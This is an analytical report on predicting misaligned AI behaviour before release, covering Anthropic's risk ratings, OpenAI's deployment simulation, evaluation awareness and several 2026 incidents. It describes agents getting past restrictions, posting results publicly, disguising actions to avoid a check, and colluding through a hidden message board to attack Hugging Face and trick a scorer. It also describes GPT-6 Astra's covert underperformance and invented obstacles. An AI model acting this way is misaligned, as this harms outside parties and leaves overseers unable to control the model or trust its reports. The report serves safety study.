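Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for previous models. It called the model the best-aligned it had released, but the model was also more capable and worked more independently. Anthropic had also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not consider these errors a significant safety risk for this model, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

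Claude Opus 5 followed in July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares it with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already rated as posing very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. The full rating, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, was "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". A rating based on such a comparison depends on the earlier assessment being accurate.

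On 14 August, Anthropic raised its general estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) gives recent cybersecurity incidents as the company's reason. In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic referred to the August report and cited "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later that month.

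The stated reason is uncertainty, not the discovery of a hidden goal. A model can cause a security incident just by pursuing its task too hard. In February, Anthropic judged that such overeagerness was unlikely to contribute to any of the pathways to catastrophe it considered. That judgment now looks less certain.

The August report also disclosed failures that affect the other premises. Those listed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* include training that exposed models' reasoning to pressure from grading, and one instance in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. The first makes reasoning that shows nothing suspicious less reassuring, as it did with Opus 4, and the second weakens the argument from safeguards. According to Mowshowitz, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, did not request an external review of this report.

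The size of the increase is hard to judge because "low" and "very low" have no fixed numerical meaning, and Anthropic could not agree on a precise probability when it wrote the pilot. Still, the change shows that a developer's confidence in a model's goals can fall within weeks, even when the model stays the same.

### A rare trigger

Anthropic's update on Mythos Preview describes a risk that audits are especially likely to miss. A rare situation might trigger misbehaviour and happen to offer a good opportunity to do harm. Anthropic expects such combinations to be "rare, but possible".

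An invented example, not one of Anthropic's, shows how little ordinary testing can reveal about triggers. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its model has a trigger. If it does, the trigger occurs in 1 in 100,000 episodes, where an episode is one task from start to finish, and the model misbehaves in half of those episodes. In all other episodes, or in every episode if there is no trigger, it misbehaves once in 10 million.

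The developer runs 10,000 tests that resemble ordinary use and finds no misbehaviour. A model without the trigger would pass all of them with probability 0.999, and a model with it would do so with probability 0.950. By Bayes's rule, the probability of a trigger is now

0.05 × 0.950 ÷ (0.05 × 0.950 + 0.95 × 0.999) = 0.048

The probability has fallen only from 5 to 4.8 per cent, because the tests had less than a 10 per cent chance of including the triggering situation. The developer then releases the model for 10 million episodes.

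| Hypothesis | Probability after the tests | Incidents if true | Contribution to expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 4.8% | 51 | 2.43 |
| No trigger | 95.2% | 1 | 0.95 |
| **Total** | | | **3.38** |

About 72 per cent of the expected incidents come from a hypothesis that is probably false. The developer would learn much more by testing the triggering situation directly. A model with the trigger would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten such tests in a row, so ten clean results would reduce the probability of a trigger to about 1 in 20,000, and a hundred would practically rule one out. Ordinary tests would take about a million episodes to encounter the situation ten times.

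It is difficult to know which situation to test. There could be 100,000 situations this rare, and testing each one a hundred times would take 10 million tests, which is also the number of episodes the developer wants to predict. An inferred goal narrows the search. If a model seems determined to complete its tasks, the developer should test situations in which it can finish only by getting around a security rule. If the inference is wrong, the developer will test the wrong situations and the probability of a trigger will stay near 4.8 per cent.

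Targeted tests also work only if the model behaves in them as it would in use. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a model with the trigger would recognise every test of that situation and behave well in all of them. The probability of a trigger would then stay at about 2.4 per cent, however many tests the model passes. This concern is realistic. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from behavioural testing without writing this down. OpenAI's deployment simulation, described below, addresses the same problem.

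### The same mistake in every copy

An employer who misjudges a new employee has usually misjudged only one person. Suppose a company hires 1,000 people, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of having some dangerous disposition. About 50 will have it, and the company can plan for that. If it uses 1,000 copies of one model instead, there is a 5 per cent chance that all of them have the disposition and a 95 per cent chance that none do, so the actual number will never be the expected 50.

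The same is true of the 3.4 incidents in the example. The developer should expect either about one incident or about 51, depending on whether it was right about the model. The incidents may also happen at the same time. If a faulty software update puts 1,000 copies in the triggering situation on the same afternoon, about 500 of them will misbehave, and a team that can investigate a few incidents a day won't be able to keep up.

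Anthropic's sixth premise addresses part of this problem. If an unusual document makes one copy of Opus 4.6 misbehave, that copy would have to pass the document or a plan to other copies, mostly through plain-text channels that people and automated monitors can read. Anthropic expects someone to notice before hundreds of copies are affected. This argument doesn't cover copies that encounter the same trigger separately, because they don't need to communicate.

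Shared weights also help the developer, because catching one copy reveals something about all of them, and the developer can then restrict or withdraw the model everywhere. Anthropic expects that a handful of clear sabotage attempts could lead it to do so. This defence works well against harm that builds up over many actions, but less well against an unmonitored copy running inside the company, where Anthropic acknowledges that even one successful attempt could have serious consequences.

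Anthropic used Claude models to score many of the tests of Opus 4.6 and to monitor its use, but related models may overlook the same things. The company considered deliberate collusion between the models unlikely. Its researchers also spent tens of hours reading transcripts and did not find many important failures that the scoring had missed.

### Propensities in the European code

Propensities are also relevant to release under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models are expected to decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before placing it on the market. To do this, they define risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, and may also include its propensities. The code lists misalignment with human intentions and a tendency to seek power among the propensities that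 can be sources of risk.

Under this approach, a developer can use evidence about a model's goals to support a release, but must still assess what the model can do. The code also requires a safety margin that accounts for the limits of the assessment, which would include any doubt about whether the model behaves in use as it did in tests.

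## OpenAI's deployment simulation

A developer can also forecast a model's behaviour without inferring any goals. OpenAI takes a large random sample of what users recently asked an older model, has the new model answer, and counts the bad answers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes this method and compares its forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with what those models did after release.

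### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Remove identifying details from recent conversations with the current model and pick user messages at random. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next response.
3. Have an automated auditor search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix a grading procedure for each, and count. The share of responses that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.
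5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare.

If 20 of 100,000 replayed responses contain a certain kind of lie, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. Ordinary safety tests show how a model responds to difficult requests, but they can't provide this figure because they deliberately include more of those requests than users would send.

The candidate writes only one response per conversation, and any earlier replies come from the older model. The simulation therefore misses mistakes that the candidate would make early in a conversation and then build on. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments.

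OpenAI used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and the coding agent Codex, so the main results are about ordinary chat. The 20 behaviours it tracked ranged from hateful content to lying about tool use.

### Forecasts and outcomes

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

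Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases where the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times, and the existing tests did so 7 times. Three of the existing tests' six misses were for extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the difficult prompts, so the tests predicted no direction.

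OpenAI also compared the simulation with the assumption that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows rates for six of the behaviours, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
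| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Presenting as fact what its reasoning says is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in the first row, which the simple assumption of no change could not. The last two rows account for most of the simulation's average error. It was closer than the simple assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. A developer cares most about the large changes, but doesn't know before release which behaviours will have them.

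Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set in April 2026, weeks after the release but before they had looked at the outcomes. A developer deciding whether to release the model would have had only the first set. Those forecasts were more accurate than the ones from the difficult prompts for seven of nine kinds of content, though the margin could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13), and they were not more accurate than the previous model's rates.

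To find the source of the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Users' requests were then the same in the real and simulated conversations, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from it, probably because OpenAI had generated the simulated responses with different software from what it uses to serve users. Without this problem, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed the software, but only forecasts for later models can show whether the large errors are gone.

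### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a misbehaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing what the developers intended. The researchers know of no other new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied.

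The researchers later ran their automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, and it found the behaviour. OpenAI could therefore have known about it before release even if nobody had thought to test for it. An observer who had inferred that GPT-5.1 liked to look diligent might have expected some shortcuts, but would hardly have guessed this one.

The discovery of calculator hacking is a single success, and the behaviour is fairly common. The GPT-5.4 forecast for the same behaviour was wrong by a factor of 21, so a sample can reveal a problem without accurately predicting how common it will be. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

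### Believing that it is a test

Replayed conversations are also harder for models to recognise as tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports an early study of evaluation awareness, which scored nine models on telling test transcripts from real ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1, the best model scored 0.83, and 0.95 when the transcripts showed agents at work.

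Williams and colleagues measured how GPT-5.2 responded to different kinds of material. The last column of the table covers metagaming, which means reasoning about graders and oversight.

| Material | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
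| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The first column of figures comes from separate runs in which GPT-5.2 classified finished transcripts. It shows that the model can recognise tests when asked, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions, but not that it reasoned about this during the task. The other two columns are closer to the model's reasoning during the task, but they include only what it wrote down.

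A model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour only in combination with a goal, such as passing the test, and the effect then depends on what the model thinks the test is for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, although most people worry that models will do better in tests than in real use.

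The test measured whether agents respect warnings. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of the attempts in which they guessed this purpose, but in only 22.8 per cent of those in which they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. That makes sense, because a model that takes a warning for a planted instruction has a good reason to ignore it. When Hsu and Arnesen changed the prompt to tell the models that they were in an evaluation, it made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The sample was small, at six models, and the test cases only approximately matched real ones.

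Other models may change their behaviour simply because they are told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a programming task that invited cheating. The line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it, while the older Fable 5.1 hardly changed (57 per cent without and 53 per cent with). This was a quick experiment on one task, and the line also hinted at the benchmark's purpose.

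Recognising a test can even make a model behave worse. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on recent experiments, describes a version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained on faulty tasks that rewarded cheating. The model refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but Anthropic could get it to help by telling it that a grader would score the answer. Knowing that a model has recognised a test is therefore not enough to tell whether the result makes its behaviour look better or worse than it would otherwise be.

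### Metagaming

In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses the word for a model's reasoning about how someone might grade, reward or monitor it, beyond what the scenario mentions. This is broader than evaluation awareness. A model that obeys a user only because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming even if it knows that the user is real.

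Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for the origin of this habit in the training of OpenAI's o3. During a stage of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no alignment training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in one rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Metagaming also rose, even on tasks where the model's reasoning did not get longer. The researchers suspect that thinking about the grader helps the model earn reward.

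A model that behaves well only because it expects someone to check might behave differently where it believes nobody keeps logs. In one test, a model records measurements that exceed a limit and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. Between the end of the reinforcement learning stage and release, o3's rate of misaligned actions in this test fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent, and its rate of metagaming from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. The researchers could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to be honest or had learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight.

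Sampling avoids this problem, but only for situations that occur in the sample. If a model behaves badly whenever a conversation leads it to believe it is unobserved, a random sample of real conversations will include such conversations in about their usual proportion, and nobody has to identify the belief that causes the behaviour.

### Coding agents and simulated tools

A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, reading files, running programs and sending requests over the network. Such a task is hard to replay because the files and services have changed since it first ran. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to forecast.

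Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools. They forecast GPT-5.5's behaviour inside the company using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex when it ran on GPT-5.4. The simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time and a database of earlier tool calls with their results. It also had read-only access to some network services.

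To measure realism, OpenAI showed a model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra information, the model picked the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time. With all the extra information, it did so 49.5 per cent of the time, about as often as if it were guessing. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned in most categories, but the paper doesn't compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's behaviour in actual use.

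As models improve, they may recognise that they are in a simulation. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledged that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal that a task is artificial, even when the task came from real use. Each new model will need a check that the simulation still works.

### Forecasts by outsiders

Only the developer has its users' private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Contributors to WildChat got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats.

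Williams and colleagues found that the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on the WildChat conversations, at a rate similar to the real rate. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger for behaviour connected with tools and longer work, such as false claims to have finished a task, than for other behaviour. This isn't surprising, given that most WildChat conversations are very short.

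They also used WildChat to rank models from four developers by how often an OpenAI model judged their responses to be misaligned. The ranking closely matched one based on Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits of high-stakes misbehaviour, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 11 models that appeared in both. Old everyday chats may therefore help reveal serious misalignment. Sheahan and Carroll also consider another explanation, that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common failings such as making things up. If so, a good score in such an audit would be weaker evidence about dangerous goals than it seems.

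### One release, two kinds of forecast

Suppose a developer wants to release a new coding assistant. People will use it much as they used the last one, but the new one can also work unattended for three days.

The developer replays 200,000 messages, and in 40 of the responses the model claims to have run tests that it never ran. The forecast is therefore 20 false claims per 100,000 messages, or 2,000 a month if users send ten million messages a month. If the forecast's errors are similar in size to OpenAI's, there is about an even chance that the real number will be between 1,300 and 3,000. The developer can use this range to decide whether false claims are a nuisance or a reason to delay release. Knowing that the model has a goal of appearing to have finished its work would explain the false claims but not predict how many there will be.

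Suppose the model also deletes other people's files to free up disk space, once in five million messages. That would be two cases a month, and the sample would have only a 4 per cent chance of containing one. The three-day tasks aren't in the sample at all, since nobody could give them to the old model. The developer needs targeted tests based on an inferred goal for both problems, as with the rare trigger above. For a model that seems determined to finish its tasks, the tests could be long tasks in which the disk fills up or a permission expires on the second day.

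The developer will also find it hardest to check the inferred goal in these cases. A month of ordinary use will show whether the figure of 2,000 was about right, but each staged task takes three days, so the developer may run only fifty. If the model behaves well in all of them, it may have no such goal, it may have recognised the staging, or the developer may have staged the wrong problems. OpenAI's long-running agents, discussed below, ran into situations that pre-release tests had missed.

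The developer can use the replayed messages it already has for a first test of the inferred goal. If the model makes false claims to appear finished, they should be more common in conversations where the task was hard to finish. If they are just as common after easy tasks, the model is probably careless about what it reports, and the developer has less reason to expect it to delete files when a disk fills up. However, these conversations are short, and the model may behave differently on the third day of a long task.

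## OpenAI's long-running agents in 2026

OpenAI had much the same problem with a real model as in the invented example of the coding assistant that works unattended for three days. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI posted on 20 July 2026, describes an internal general-purpose model designed to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed.

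### A result posted in public

Earlier models that ran into a restriction would stop and return to the user, but the new model often kept trying. In one internal test, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which are to submit results on a public website. It spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions that should have kept it from reaching the site, then published its result. Earlier models had failed to get past the restrictions and had given up on that part of the task.

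OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The result was harmless, but OpenAI could not have taken it back if it had been confidential.

### Goal, belief or persistence?

Someone who expected this model to stop at the restriction, as earlier models had, could have been wrong about its goal, its persistence, or what it believed was allowed.

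The goal seems to have changed little. The earlier models were apparently also trying to make the public submission, since they gave up only because they couldn't get through.

A mistaken belief is more plausible. The model had two conflicting instructions, like the models in the shutdown tests, and may have thought that the contest's instruction took precedence. It may also have lost track of the instruction about Slack, since OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs. But a mistake about where to post doesn't explain why the model spent an hour getting past a restriction. In another run, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and an automated check blocked it. It then disguised what it was doing, and said both to the user and in its reasoning that it did this to avoid the check. It knew that the check was there, although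 it may have regarded it as a technical obstacle rather than a prohibition.

The published evidence best supports persistence, because OpenAI observed models differing in persistence on the same task. A model that stops at a restriction may respect it or may have run out of ideas. Both explanations fit the older models' behaviour, and they lead to different predictions only once a model can keep going. In inverse planning terms, the planner changed while the goal stayed much the same.

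As a hypothetical example, suppose each attempt to get past a restriction has a 2 per cent chance of success. A model that gives up after one attempt would get past it in 2 per cent of runs, while one that makes up to fifty attempts would do so in 64 per cent (1 − 0.98^50). A test that ends after five attempts would put the second model's rate at only about 10 per cent. Tests built for shorter tasks can therefore miss the problem even if they include the right restriction.

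### Pausing, testing and returning

OpenAI first paused internal access to the model. It then built new tests from the incidents and found that a model that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in use. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and the model then stayed aligned for longer. This suggests that forgetting had contributed to the failures, but OpenAI gives no figures, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

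OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's actions. Older controls approved or blocked one action at a time, so they could miss a forbidden result reached through steps that each looked acceptable. The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. OpenAI also gave users a better view of what the model had done.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Unlike the deployment simulation, the replay used situations chosen because the model had misbehaved in them. It could show whether the monitor detected familiar kinds of misbehaviour, but not whether it would detect new kinds or how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.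 The model also didn't necessarily repeat its original actions, partly because OpenAI couldn't reconstruct the situations perfectly, so an uneventful replay might mean only that the model did something else this time.

The severity ratings also need some caution, because what a model attempted is more useful for predicting what it will do next than whether it succeeded. In one case that the monitor missed, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out and nothing happened. In another, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees.

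OpenAI then restored limited access. In its 20 July post, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since access resumed. The same day, it concluded that other agents, in its cybersecurity tests, had probably broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability, so it ran them without the safeguards it uses in its products and relied on isolated environments to contain them.

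Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages through an internal service. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and calls "highly persistent". The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The discussion below does not assume that the research model was the one in the July post.

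Many of the agents had tasks that no one could complete. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The longer OpenAI allowed agents to reason, the more likely they were to use the board. OpenAI names three causes of the incident: the agents' persistence, the impossible tasks and the messages from other agents.

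### What the agents wanted

The first explanation, which Fortune (2026) reported in late July, was that the agents had been looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. That is evidence against vandalism, but an agent looking for something other than the answers might also have behaved cautiously.

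METR concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to find out how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. The best evidence is that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't submit these flags because they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for getting the flag in the wrong way.

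This belief was false. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and an agent could have got a perfect score by handing in the flag. An observer who knew that the agents wanted to pass and how OpenAI really scored them would have predicted that they would submit their flags and finish. METR can explain the false belief, as Dennett's procedure requires, because the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym.

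METR also used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts, so most had both labels. It classified the scorer as the main motive for around 60 per cent, and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30 per cent. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully. It thinks the two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want another agent's record for clues about scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose records it was reading. The proportions are therefore weaker evidence than the unused flags.

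Even the unused flags don't completely rule out the first explanation. A full working solution would have satisfied the check that the agents imagined, so an agent that had the flag could still have wanted one. But many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. The two motives lead to different predictions:

| What happens next | Agent looking for solutions | Agent looking for information about the scorer |
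|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face removes all stored solutions | Loses interest in Hugging Face | Keeps searching |
| The agent becomes certain that its task is impossible | Stops searching for a solution | Has more reason to search |
| The agent gets into OpenAI's evaluation systems | Looks for successful attempts | Looks for the scoring program |
| The agent learns that nobody checks how it got the flag | Submits the flag | Submits the flag |

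The predictions in the last row agree because both motives serve the same final goal, a passing score. A developer who had inferred only that goal could have predicted that correcting the agents' belief would probably end the search, but not where the agents would search before that.

Investigators could have tested the last row as Ward and colleagues propose, by guaranteeing that the scorer would accept the flag and checking whether the agents still attacked. METR could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated the research model after the incident. The agents also compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Their behaviour there might have helped to distinguish the two motives, but OpenAI had limited the investigation to events up to that date.

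### What they knew and whom they helped

The agents' beliefs about what was permitted were mostly accurate. METR found no agent that had concluded that breaking into Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but went ahead with it: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the attack malicious and refused to take part. The agent that had found the first way into Hugging Face later vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would be social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). The agents evidently had some scruples, but an observer would have had trouble predicting which actions they would refuse.

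Some agents risked failing their task, or ended their run early, to get information about the scorer for the others, so an observer who assumed that each agent cared only about its own score would also have been wrong. Many of these agents had already seen the flag and believed this disqualified them, so they thought they had little to lose. One with a very large budget left for further work hesitated, then agreed, reasoning that its own prospects might already be close to nothing. Others wrote explicitly that they wanted to help their peers. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes they generalised from this to unofficial channels.

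The agents rarely wrote about deceiving people, but they often wrote about deceiving the scorer and getting past automated security checks. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human to what was going on, and none that did. This behaviour fits agents pursuing a passing score better than agents with a long-term plan against OpenAI, but METR warns that its searches could have missed a few serious exceptions.

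Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent soon joined it. In its case for Opus 4.6, Anthropic assumed that someone would notice misbehaviour before it spread to many copies. At OpenAI, misbehaviour spread to about 700 agents, and the company did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

### Comparing the accounts

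OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's. OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", the motive METR ranked second. It also describes their attempts to trick the evaluator. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary for Redwood Research, Greenblatt (2026) gives learning about the scorer as the most common reason for joining. Other reasons included getting solutions and access to shared infrastructure. This agrees with METR's conclusion but doesn't independently confirm it, because both come from the same joint investigation. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking it was not part of their assignment.

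The accounts also differ on how far the agents succeeded in falsifying their records. METR found planted output in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, all of it from small and obvious tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both claims can be true if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. METR based its conclusions about motive mostly on the agents' written reasoning, and it found no sign that the agents had tried to falsify that reasoning.

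The Decoder reports that METR had called for investigations into both the motives behind such incidents and how training produced those motives. METR's investigation covered only the motives, because OpenAI's agreed list of seven questions did not cover training.

OpenAI examined the training only after the attack. In one of the runs that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they were not supposed to use, and sometimes earned reward for it. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind rose sharply. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May. Like the maze agents' training history, this record could have helped OpenAI predict that an agent whose task was blocked would look for another route and for other agents to help it.

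### Warnings before the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service, and investigators found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the weaknesses it found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to communicate.

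OpenAI had closed one route without changing the agents' goal. They still had impossible tasks and plenty of time, so anyone who had inferred that goal would have expected them to look for another route. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for its response were not aware of the message board or its significance at that point.

### The cost to outsiders

Hugging Face discovered and contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement when it disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but that does not settle who is liable for the damage. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach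 caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. They also misused an account at another organisation and an application belonging to a cloud provider's customer.

None of these outsiders had chosen to use the research model, and OpenAI had no plans to offer it to anyone. The model still put them at risk, even though it was only used inside the company.

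### New rules for training and release

OpenAI is now extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also setting severity thresholds for misbehaviour during training, which will determine whether it contains the model at once, corrects it during the run, or corrects it before the next run. Training schedules will therefore depend partly on how the model behaves and how many false alarms the monitors raise. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

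The company also plans to test alignment throughout a model's life, including in models that it uses only internally or to train other models.

OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, running ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions of its products reduced the models' tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100. A developer might therefore be able to justify releasing a model with those protections even if it couldn't justify running the same model without them. But OpenAI designed this test after the incident, based on a failure it already understood. During a customer's three-day task, a persistent model may run into a restriction that neither the instructions nor the test covers.

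## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 August 2026, while OpenAI was still investigating the Hugging Face attack, its staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it was about to release, sometimes did too little, which was almost the opposite problem. Safety and alignment researchers complained that Astra added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. One researcher's project, which used Astra to evaluate sabotage by AI models, made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

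OpenAI published its findings on 4 November, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 describes them in detail in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. OpenAI calls the behaviour covert underperformance, because Astra appeared to continue with a task while quietly doing less of it. In one case, a researcher was training a model to evade a monitoring system, and Astra withheld a fix that would have helped without telling the researcher. In another, Astra left a grading model's reasoning out of a data export and chose not to mention the omission in its summary. Researchers can use another model after an open refusal, but covert underperformance may lead them to conclude that a method fails when nobody has properly tried it.

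### The same code under two labels

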